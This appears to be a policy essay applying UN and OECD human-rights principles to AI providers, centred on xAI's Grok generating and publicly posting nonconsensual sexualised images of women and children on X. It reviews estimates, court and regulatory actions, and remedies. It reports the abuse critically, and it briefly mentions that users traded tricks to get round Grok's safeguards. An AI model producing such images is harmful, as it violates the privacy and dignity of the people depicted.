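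On the day the UN mission published its report, Facebook banned accounts in Myanmar that it said had inflamed ethnic and religious tensions, according to Silicon Republic. The company preserved data from 2018 and later began giving some of it to UN investigators of international crimes, according to an update to its original statement (Facebook, 2018).

Meta has partly acknowledged playing a role in the violence, but Amnesty International reports that the company treated Rohingya requests for a remedy as requests for "philanthropy", which implies that any help would be voluntary. Principle 22 allows a company to take this position if it was only directly linked to the harm, but not if it contributed to it.

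### What users did with Grok

xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, developed Grok. Elon Musk owned both xAI and X. Grok had its own account on X, and anyone could reply to another person's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini". The account would then post the altered picture publicly.

AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) covers 50,000 posts asking Grok for images between 25 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. It found that 95% of mentions of Grok's account were replies to other people's posts, and that 83% of requesters appeared to be men. The model carried out simple requests, so users didn't have to trick it.

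Several product decisions made this possible. In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on Grok's own website. In December it gave all users image generation and editing features, according to a lawsuit that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, filed in November 2026. Jones alleges that the company removed industry-standard safeguards to attract users. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the suit also quotes Grok's published instructions to "assume good intent" and not to treat "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily meaning underage.

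It is sensible to assume good intent when a user asks about poisons for a detective story, but much less so when a user asks a model to remove a stranger's clothes in a photo, because almost no good intention would explain that request.

On 24 December Musk encouraged people to try the editing feature, and on 31 December he posted an edited picture of himself in a bikini and another of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on it. Requests surged after these posts, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools* (2026). The timing suggests that he helped popularise this use of Grok, although the trend was already growing and press coverage may also have attracted users.

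### How many images did Grok make?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate produced the best-known estimate, that Grok made three million sexualised images on X in 11 days. It sampled 20,000 of the about 4.6 million images Grok had made there. An AI-assisted analysis classified 12,995 images in the sample (65%) as sexualised, and the group applied that share to the total, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

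The New York Times (2026) based its own estimate on more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. It counted only sexualised images of women and called the result conservative. Two earlier estimates measured the rate of production. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh put it at about 6,700 images an hour, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk’s xAI finally blocks nude image generation following pressure from regulators*. The detection company Copyleaks watched a stream of Grok's images on 31 December and found roughly one nonconsensual image a minute, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

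| Estimate | Period | Images counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of 20,000 images |
| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days | Sexualised images of adults and children | 65%, or about 3 million |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
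| Copyleaks | 31 December | Nonconsensual sexualised images in the stream it watched | About one a minute |

The gap between 41% and 65% comes mainly from different definitions and judgments about what counts as sexualised, rather than from chance. If the center drew its 20,000 images at random, its sampling error is less than one percentage point.

It is also unclear how many of the three million sexualised images were violations. The center did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some pictures showed invented people, and some users may have edited photographs of themselves. The center's estimate of 23,338 sexualised images of children is less precise, because it depends on only about 100 images in the sample. Chance alone could shift it by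 about a fifth in either direction, and a person's age can be hard to judge from a picture.

These estimates leave out pictures that people made in Grok's separate app and on its website. When AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok, most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity.

xAI's classification doesn't depend on which estimate is best. Even if only one in ten of the three million pictures violated a real person's privacy or dignity, Grok would have produced 300,000 such pictures in 11 days.

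### What xAI knew

People had been using Grok to remove women's clothes in pictures since at least May 2025, when the press began reporting it. By December, xAI should therefore have known about the pattern on its own service, as well as about undressing apps in general.

X had also identified generative AI as a significant source of illegal content in the risk assessments that European law requires, according to AI Forensics. But *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X did not assess Grok in any of its three annual reports. X classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

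On 28 December Grok's account posted an apology for sexualised images of two young girls, and a few days later it posted that "we've identified lapses in safeguards". These posts are weak evidence of what xAI's managers knew, because a chatbot can produce an apology whenever a user asks for one. Musk's warning on 3 January, the day after French and Indian authorities acted, is better evidence. He said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. xAI plainly knew about the abuse by that date at the latest.

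### The successive restrictions

On 3 January X promised strong action against illegal content but left the editing feature on. On 9 January it let only paying subscribers send image requests to Grok's account. Everyone else could still edit pictures with another button on X and in the separate app.

A paywall does some good, because fewer people can use the feature and payment details make users easier to trace. But paying users made 22% of the images before the change, and Grok continued to serve them. Virginia alleges that the change "simply made that generation profitable".

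On 14 January X announced that it had stopped all users from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where this was illegal. The second restriction falls short of the Guiding Principles. A woman in a fake picture suffers much the same harm wherever the user lives, and under the Principles a company should respect human rights even where the law requires less.

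The restrictions had an effect. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to less than 10% by 13–14 January. But AI Forensics' researchers could still make sexualised images of individuals on 20 January, and Grok complied with most of the Reuters reporters' test requests that month. In June, Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

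X was also slow to remove images. Of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found in its sample, 29% were still accessible on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. People with a direct link could open some images even after X had removed the posts.

### What courts, regulators and UN bodies have decided

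The Dutch organisation Offlimits took xAI and X to court in Amsterdam. xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse and should not be penalised for what malicious users did, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI-generated undressing images* (2026). In March, Offlimits demonstrated that Grok could still undress people in pictures without their consent. The companies claimed they had made this impossible, but the court found reasonable doubt about that claim, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content*.

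On 26 March it banned the companies from using Grok to undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform for as long as people could exploit it to make illegal content. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Offlimits (2026) argues that the ban applies worldwide in practice, because Grok doesn't check where the people in the pictures live.

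The court's interim judgment applied a stricter legal test than the Guiding Principles do. A company can carry out good due diligence without making misuse impossible. The judgment alone therefore doesn't show that xAI contributed to the harm, but the demonstration is good evidence that xAI's safeguards were still weak two months after it tightened them.

The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January into the company that runs X. Ofcom cannot include xAI because the law limits its power over the creation of images by standalone chatbots, as MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) contains no findings yet on whether X broke those duties. Britain's privacy regulator is investigating separately.

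The European Commission opened a case on 26 January over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. It had not reached a decision by 3 December, when Vergnolle called the case a test of whether Europe would enforce its existing rules. A separate European ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect that week. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had violated the country's privacy law.

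Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under consumer protection laws, and their allegations remain unproven. The company replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that it adjusted its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users.

UN bodies have condemned this kind of abuse without saying whether the provider caused it, contributed to it or was directly linked to it. In January, the UN human rights office and other agencies warned about AI threats to children, according to UN News' *From deepfakes to grooming* (2026). In February, UNICEF expressed alarm in *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) about tools that turn children's photographs into sexualised images. A UN special rapporteur has urged X to adopt a policy based on the Guiding Principles, but that request concerned how X moderates the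 posts of human rights defenders.

Human Rights Watch came closest to applying the Principles. It wrote that AI companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and cannot simply shift responsibility onto users. It also wrote that companies had recklessly released AI tools that were "causing foreseeable harm", but this wording describes the tools, not the companies, as causing the harm. Human Rights Watch did not discuss the three categories.

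### Which category fits xAI?

#### The case for linkage

xAI's argument in Amsterdam comes close to a claim of linkage. Users chose every victim and wrote every request, and xAI's terms of service prohibited violating a person's privacy and sexualising children. If its safeguards had been sound, this would be a good defence. Since most of the users were probably private individuals, xAI might even have fallen outside all three categories on the OECD's reading.

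But a prompt such as "put her in a bikini" is a direct request, not an ingenious way round a safeguard. xAI had a rule against the abuse but did little to enforce it. In the Reuters test, ChatGPT and Gemini refused the same or nearly identical requests.

Linkage may be the right category for some later pictures. xAI would have a much better case for that category if a user had defeated a good filter with an elaborate new trick. But Virginia alleges that users openly traded such tricks and that the company was slow to respond. Once a trick is public, a provider can rely on this defence only if it fixes the weakness within a reasonable time.

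#### The case for cause

The case for calling xAI the cause is stronger than it would be for an ordinary chatbot provider. The person who threatened the journalist still had to send the messages, whereas a user on X could do no more than make the request, because Grok made the picture and its account published it. This use was also common at the height of the trend, when about half of the images in the AI Forensics sample showed people in minimal clothing.

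Still, Grok's editing feature had ordinary uses, such as removing a lamp post from a holiday photograph, so it was not an undressing app. The user usually chose a particular woman and asked Grok to undress her. xAI caused the harm on its own only if Grok sexualised someone whom the user had not asked it to sexualise. In the typical case, the harmful purpose came from the user, so "contributed" describes xAI's role better than "caused".

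The paywall doesn't change this, because users still supplied the harmful purpose. But xAI's conduct became harder to excuse when it kept selling a feature it knew people were abusing.

#### The case for contribution

All three of Ruggie's factors point to contribution. xAI enabled the abuse by letting anyone alter a stranger's photograph with a one-sentence request and by publishing the result. It also encouraged the abuse to some extent. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini harmed nobody, but together with the marketing of Grok as "spicy", it presented undressing people as a joke that others could join.

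xAI should have known about the risk before December and did know about the abuse by 3 January. Its response was late and partial. The share of such images fell from half to less than a tenth in about two weeks, so the company evidently had effective measures available and could have introduced them before giving the feature to everyone. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, which may help explain why it didn't.

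The contribution was also substantial. Someone with the right skills could have made these pictures before, but few would have made so many or placed them directly under the victim's post.

xAI therefore contributed to the harm, at least from the December launch until the restrictions of mid-January. The evidence is less complete for the months since then, although the Dutch demonstration suggests that the contribution continued into March. X contributed as well, because it built Grok into its platform and distributed the pictures. If X had belonged to someone else, it would have been in the position of an API customer that releases a risky product without checking it. Since the two companies had the same owner, neither can plausibly say that it was unable to influence the other.

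### Ranking posts and generating content

Meta and xAI both belong in the contribution category, but they contributed in different ways. Facebook's algorithms gave existing hateful posts in Myanmar a larger audience, while Grok created the fake pictures of women in bikinis.

Contribution is easier to prove against a company that generates content than against one that ranks users' posts. Measuring Meta's part requires estimating how many more people saw a post because of how Facebook ranked it, and how those people then behaved. With Grok, each picture is evidence of what the model added. The harm in Myanmar was far worse, but the severity of a harm is a separate question from how clearly a company was involved in it.

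Meta's defence is weaker than xAI's in one respect. xAI can say that a user asked for each picture, but a user who posts a hateful message on Facebook doesn't ask Meta to show it to more people than other messages. Meta makes that decision itself.

Hosting content and generating it also call for different precautions. A platform mostly deals with posts that already exist, so it can remove them or stop promoting them after a complaint, while a company that generates content can refuse the request. The company also has the user's instructions. A request to undress a named woman in an image is usually clear by itself, though requests for text are often harder to judge. A Facebook moderator might have needed to know Burmese, local slang and recent events to recognise a call for violence.

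Grok on X both generated pictures and distributed them. A picture made in the separate app may stay on the user's phone, but one that Grok posts on X is public at once, and X's algorithms can then promote it, as Facebook's algorithms promoted posts in Myanmar. When the European Commission opened its case about Grok, it also extended an existing investigation into the systems X uses to recommend posts.

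## What does a provider owe once it is linked or has contributed?

Whether a provider contributed to the threats against the journalist or is only directly linked to them, it should use whatever influence it has over the sender. The main practical difference is that a contributor should also help provide a remedy.

### Duties in each category

The United Nations sets out these duties in Principles 19 and 22, and the OECD does so in paragraphs 21 to 23 of its commentary.

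| Provider's involvement | Its own conduct | The party doing the harm | The person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Usually the provider itself | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| Contributed to it | Stop or prevent its contribution | Use leverage to reduce the remaining harm as far as possible | Provide a remedy or cooperate in one |
| Directly linked to it | Seek to prevent or reduce the harm | Use leverage, and try to gain more if it has too little | No duty to provide a remedy, though it may help |
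| None of these | Keep checking for foreseeable misuse | No specific duty | No specific duty |

A provider that has contributed to harm has to end its own contribution as well as stop the user. Suppose the model wrote the threats because its safeguards weakened whenever a request mentioned a novel. The provider uses its leverage when it bans the sender, but it ends its contribution only when it fixes that flaw for all users.

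Under paragraph 23, a linked provider should also try to influence the party at fault to remedy the harm as well as to stop it. If a property company had paid the sender, the provider would not itself have to compensate the journalist, but it should press the company to do so. When nobody can find the sender, the provider has no one to press, so this duty requires almost nothing.

BSR points out that companies with adequate safeguards will have fewer harms to remedy. This gives providers a good reason to invest in prevention, but it also means that someone harmed despite good safeguards may get nothing from the only company she can identify. When helping takes as little effort as searching its records for a threatening message, a linked provider seems to have little reason to refuse.

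### Leverage over someone known only as an account

A provider can rarely change an anonymous user's mind, but it can make its model less useful for abuse. The OECD suggests doing this by turning away risky users, limiting how much a system produces per hour, restricting features or uses, and suspending the system.

#### Warnings and bans

The mildest measure is a warning. It causes an innocent user little inconvenience, and it may be enough to stop a teenager who is angry with a classmate and hasn't thought about the consequences. Providers can base warnings on their usage policies. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that providers make these policies legally binding by including them in their terms of service. But a breach of contract matters little to someone whose name the provider doesn't know, and a detailed warning can teach a determined abuser which words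 to avoid.

A banned user can open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. How well a ban works therefore depends partly on how hard it is to get a new account. Getting a new e-mail address takes a minute, while getting a new telephone number or payment card takes more effort.

The OECD treats ending a business relationship as a last resort, and often prefers a company to stay and press for improvement. That makes sense when the relationship is with a factory whose workers could lose their jobs if the company left. Nobody depends on a harasser's account in this way, so a provider can close it much sooner. But it will sometimes ban the wrong person, such as a crime writer who could lose months of notes. Ranking Digital Rights, a group that evaluates technology companies, calls for an appeals process whenever a company restricts a user's account in *Introducing RDR’s Preliminary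 Standards for Generative AI*.

#### Usage limits

A volume limit works even if the provider doesn't know who the user is or what they want. Suppose each account can write at most 20 messages a day to the same private individual. Someone who wants to write 300 threats then needs 15 days or 15 accounts. Using 15 accounts is faster, but 15 new accounts all writing to the same person on one day are easier to notice than one.

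The limit has to apply to messages rather than requests, or the sender could ask for all 300 messages in a single document. Even then, it would not prevent a single threat that is frightening enough by itself.

#### Checks on API customers

Providers have more influence over API customers. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, notes that API access lets providers monitor and control how others use a model, but that developers may still bypass its safety measures through prompts or further training. The Center for American Progress (2024), a think tank, expected most use of generative AI to come through APIs. It complained that most model developers at the time did not require any significant safety features from companies that built on their models.

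BSR considers the usual "know-your-customer" checks too narrow because they mainly compare customers with sanctions lists. It wants providers to consider a customer's human rights record, its market and the likely uses of its product. In one example, a model developer gives API access without due diligence to a company that has often sold to authoritarian governments. The company builds a tool for analysing surveillance footage, and a state uses it to identify members of outlawed religions.

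A customer can get past a check at registration by using a front company, buying access through a reseller or lying about its product. The check also misses customers that change their business later. The provider should therefore compare each customer's stated use with what its app requests. If a supposed travel agency sends thousands of requests to summarise private messages between couples, the provider should find out why.

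When the provider finds a problem, it can agree on what the OECD calls a corrective action plan, with deadlines and measures of progress. The maker of the app that imitates a user's friends might be given a week to stop it from impersonating relatives. According to the United Nations commentary, the more severe the abuse, the sooner a company needs to see change before deciding whether to end the relationship. The app's maker had six months after the charity's first warning, which is far too long when men are using the app to find women in hiding.

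#### Sharing information with other companies

A user banned from one chatbot can try another, so providers have reason to warn each other, within the limits of competition law. Technology companies already share information about suspicious accounts to protect children, through a programme called Lantern. BSR has assessed the programme's effects on human rights.

Providers should share methods of misuse freely, since a description of a new jailbreak, for example, identifies nobody and helps every provider close the gap. They should share identifying details, such as an e-mail address or a device identifier, only in the most serious cases and with a way for the person to correct an error. Those details may help a competitor recognise an abuser, but they can also spread one company's mistake across the industry. Neither kind of sharing will stop someone who registers with new details or runs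 an open-weight model at home.

#### Referral to the police

The police can reach the person behind the account, which a provider usually can't. A user can make this harder by giving false details and hiding their IP address, and the police may not investigate anyway.

Reporting a user to the police can also be dangerous. In some countries a harsh joke about the president is a crime, and a report could put a dissident in prison. A provider therefore needs to consider both how serious the threat is and what the police are likely to do with a report. When someone's life is in immediate danger, the provider may have to decide within minutes whether to report.

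#### Do these measures work?

Under Principle 20, a company should track whether its response is effective, using suitable indicators and feedback from the people affected. Ranking Digital Rights also wants providers of generative AI to publish figures on how they enforce their policies. But the number of bans or police referrals measures only how much enforcement took place, not whether it was effective.

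More useful measures would be how many banned users return, how soon the provider finds them, and whether the abuse of a particular victim stops. Perhaps only the victim or someone who supports her will know whether it has stopped, so a provider could ask press-freedom groups whether their members are still receiving threats in the same style.

Some of the clearest evidence of an effect comes from Grok. After X introduced restrictions, Grok's images on X showed people in minimal clothing far less often. The restrictions changed what the product would do for large groups of users, without X having to identify each abuser. One case can't prove that such changes generally work better than bans, and some users may have moved to other tools. But when users are anonymous, product changes have an advantage over bans because people can't get round them by opening a new account.

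### Remedy when nobody can find the sender

In *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms*, Pi and Proctor (2025) criticise AI regulation for concentrating on prevention and argue that people also need ways to challenge and repair harm that has already happened. OECD Watch makes a related complaint that the OECD's AI guidance does not explicitly identify where other AI standards and laws fall short on remedy.

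The goal of remedy, according to the OECD, is to restore people to the situation they would have been in without the harm. Nobody can give the journalist back the weeks she spent in fear, but she can still get some of what she lost. The OECD lists five forms of remedy, and BSR's *Practitioner Guidance for Human Rights-Based AI Governance* (2025), which summarises its guide to remedy, uses the same five. They could apply to the journalist and to a woman in a fake nude as follows:

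| Form of remedy | The journalist | The woman in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Help with removing threats posted in public | Removal of the picture and blocking of new copies |
| Compensation | Lost earnings and the cost of new locks | Lost earnings and the cost of finding copies |
| Rehabilitation | Counselling and security advice | Counselling and legal help |
| Satisfaction | An apology and an explanation of how the model came to write the threats | An apology and a statement that the picture is fake |
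| Guarantee against repetition | Better detection of threats in bulk | A model that refuses such requests |

#### A complaints channel for people without accounts

The journalist first needs someone to complain to. A company's own response to complaints will often be the quickest and most efficient route to a remedy, according to OHCHR B-Tech's *Designing and implementing effective company-based grievance mechanisms* (2021). BSR recommends that companies that build AI products make it easy for users and other affected people to report problems. In several of BSR's examples of misuse, the people affected have no way to tell the developer.

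A form designed for users might ask her for a link to the conversation, which only the sender has. She should be able to submit the messages themselves, or have a friend or charity do it for her if she can't bear to read them again.

She may also not know which company's model wrote the threats. BSR proposes a single point of contact to coordinate remedy, so that companies can't keep sending a victim to one another. That contact would usually be the company that deals directly with the victim, but no company deals directly with her. A sensible rule would be that the first company she contacts keeps responsibility for her complaint until another accepts it. If that company finds no trace of the messages in its records, it should tell her so and suggest where else to ask.

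#### Removal and evidence

A provider can delete a fake picture from its own service and ask other sites to remove their copies. It can also create a digital fingerprint of the picture, which lets participating sites block copies. A fingerprint may fail if someone alters the picture enough, and it doesn't remove copies from people's phones. A provider can remove even less when threats are sent by e-mail, so the records matter more in the journalist's case.

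The provider may have the sender's prompts, payment details and IP addresses, which could help the police. If it closes the account and deletes everything, it may destroy the best evidence against the sender. After a credible complaint, it should preserve the relevant records, tell the journalist it has done so and explain how the police or a court can request them. According to the United Nations commentary, alleged crimes typically require cooperation with judicial mechanisms.

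The provider should not normally give her the sender's details directly. A stalker could pretend to be a victim of threats in order to learn where a woman lives. A court or the police can check who is asking and why.

A provider should preserve its records before it has worked out whether it caused, contributed to or is directly linked to the harm, because the records may be gone by the time any dispute over that is settled. Preserving them costs little and doesn't require the provider to admit that it contributed.

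#### Who pays?

Compensation is harder to arrange, because a contributor may owe only its own share of the harm. Suppose the journalist lost €8,000 in earnings and spent €2,000 on security. Most people would want the sender to pay the larger part, but if nobody finds the sender, either the provider pays more than its share or the journalist bears some of the loss.

The Guiding Principles have no formula for how much of the loss a provider should cover. One approach is to ask how much harm the provider's failing added. A determined sender might have written ten threats by hand, while the model made several hundred possible. If the journalist could have coped with ten but stopped working because of the hundreds, the provider should cover most of her losses. Where the added harm is impossible to work out, the better rule is for the provider to pay in full and recover what it can from the sender,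 because it is far better able than she is to bear the loss and look for the sender.

Assessing each claim individually would be too slow for abuse on the scale seen with Grok. A provider could set up a fund that pays a fixed sum to anyone who appears in a sexualised picture its model made without her consent. The claimant would have to show that she is the person in the picture, but not how much harm it did her. Some people would receive too little, and they should still be free to claim more elsewhere.

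#### What providers have offered

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the espionage campaign and the abuse of Grok, providers mostly offered apologies, warnings to those targeted, and changes to their products and procedures.

Some of these steps count as satisfaction or guarantees against repetition, and others help victims protect themselves. People who want compensation have generally had to sue. A public apology is of limited use to someone who needs counselling now.

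### The costs to other people's rights

#### Monitoring and privacy

Almost every measure against an unknown abuser affects people who have done nothing wrong. BSR acknowledges that detecting misuse can require monitoring, which conflicts with techniques that protect users' privacy. It calls privacy an "enabling right" because people who feel watched may be afraid to exercise other rights. For example, someone who suspects that strangers read their conversations may not ask a chatbot about an HIV test or religious doubts.

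Automated checks can reduce the intrusion if employees read only the conversations the system flags, though some of those will be innocent. A provider can also check only for a narrow set of serious abuses and leave rude or embarrassing conversations alone.

How long a provider should keep its records is a harder question. Deleting them early protects users if someone hacks the company or a government demands their data, but it may destroy evidence a victim needs. The journalist received threats for several weeks, so a provider that deleted everything after a day could not have helped her. A reasonable compromise is to delete conversations after a limited period and keep them longer only if they match a complaint or a serious alert.

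#### Identity checks and anonymity

A passport check would make bans much more effective, but it would end anonymity for everyone. Kaye (2015), reporting as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, argued that any restriction on anonymity must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. "Necessary" means more than useful or desirable, and a proportionate measure is the least intrusive one that might achieve the aim. Kaye recommended that states not make identification a condition of access to online services.

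The concern is older than the internet. States negotiating the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights rejected a proposed clause to prohibit anonymity, partly because an author might need anonymity for protection.

Kaye was writing mainly about states and drew no conclusions about companies' responsibilities for the security of communications. But he did say companies should permit anonymous communication and reconsider their own restrictions on it. His argument applies fairly well to a chatbot, because freedom of expression includes the right to seek information, and people ask chatbots things they would not ask under their own names. It applies less well to a tool that sends thousands of messages, because restricting that tool leaves people free to ask and to speak.

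By this reasoning, a passport check for every chatbot user would be disproportionate. Usage limits and better refusals would prevent much of the same abuse, and a serious criminal could use someone else's passport. An identity check for a risky feature, such as voice cloning or bulk messaging, is easier to defend because people could still use the ordinary chatbot anonymously. Even then, the provider should keep as little of the identity data as it can, because a list of the real names behind millions of private conversations would be very attractive to thieves and secret police.

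### Should the model answer? BSR's method applied

Refusals have drawbacks too, and BSR's "counterbalancing" method is meant for such conflicts. BSR demonstrates it with election questions, where a chatbot's mistakes could mislead voters. It concludes that refusing all such questions may be unnecessary if the model can reliably give basic facts, such as the date of the vote. Stricter limits may be justified in the month of an election, when errors could do the most damage.

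In a harder case, a woman tells a chatbot that her former husband always seems to know where she is, and asks where people hide tracking devices in cars and how to find one. A stalker could send the same message to learn where to hide a tracker. BSR's five questions help the provider decide whether its model should refuse.

The woman has a right to seek information, and her safety may depend on it. The model could refuse and try to uphold the principle behind that right in another way, by giving her the number of a domestic violence charity. That would help, but the line may be closed at night, or her former husband may be able to see her calls, so a referral is worth adding to an answer but is a poor substitute for one.

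**Does the restriction have a legitimate aim?** It does, because stalking endangers people's privacy and sometimes their lives.

A complete refusal isn't necessary. The model can explain where to look, how to get a mechanic to help, and why she might want to speak to the police or a charity before removing a device, since its disappearance could alert the man who put it there. It can leave out which trackers are hardest to detect and how to disable the alerts that some of them send. Some risk remains, because someone who wants to hide a tracker could use the same list of places.

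To apply the least intrusive restriction, the model should refuse only the details that mainly help someone hide a tracker and answer the rest. Its response should also depend on the whole conversation. If the same user asked ten minutes earlier how to find out where an ex-wife parks, that is good reason for the model to refuse the later question too.

A provider should respond without discrimination, whether or not the user is a woman, writes fluent English or lives in a rich country. The provider also shouldn't demand a police report, because many victims never dared to file one.

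The best decision is therefore to answer only in part. Another provider might reasonably choose a different limit, for example by describing only a professional inspection. BSR accepts that the method can leave several acceptable options and suggests consulting the people affected. Domestic violence charities could review sample answers and explain which details their clients need and which ones stalkers already use.

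The method requires the provider to explain why it allowed some details and refused others, but it doesn't establish how many stalkers will ask the question, or how much weight to give each of them against a frightened woman. If a stalker later used the answer to hide a tracker, a record of this reasoning about which details to allow, together with the test results and the charities' advice, would help the provider argue that it was only linked to the harm.
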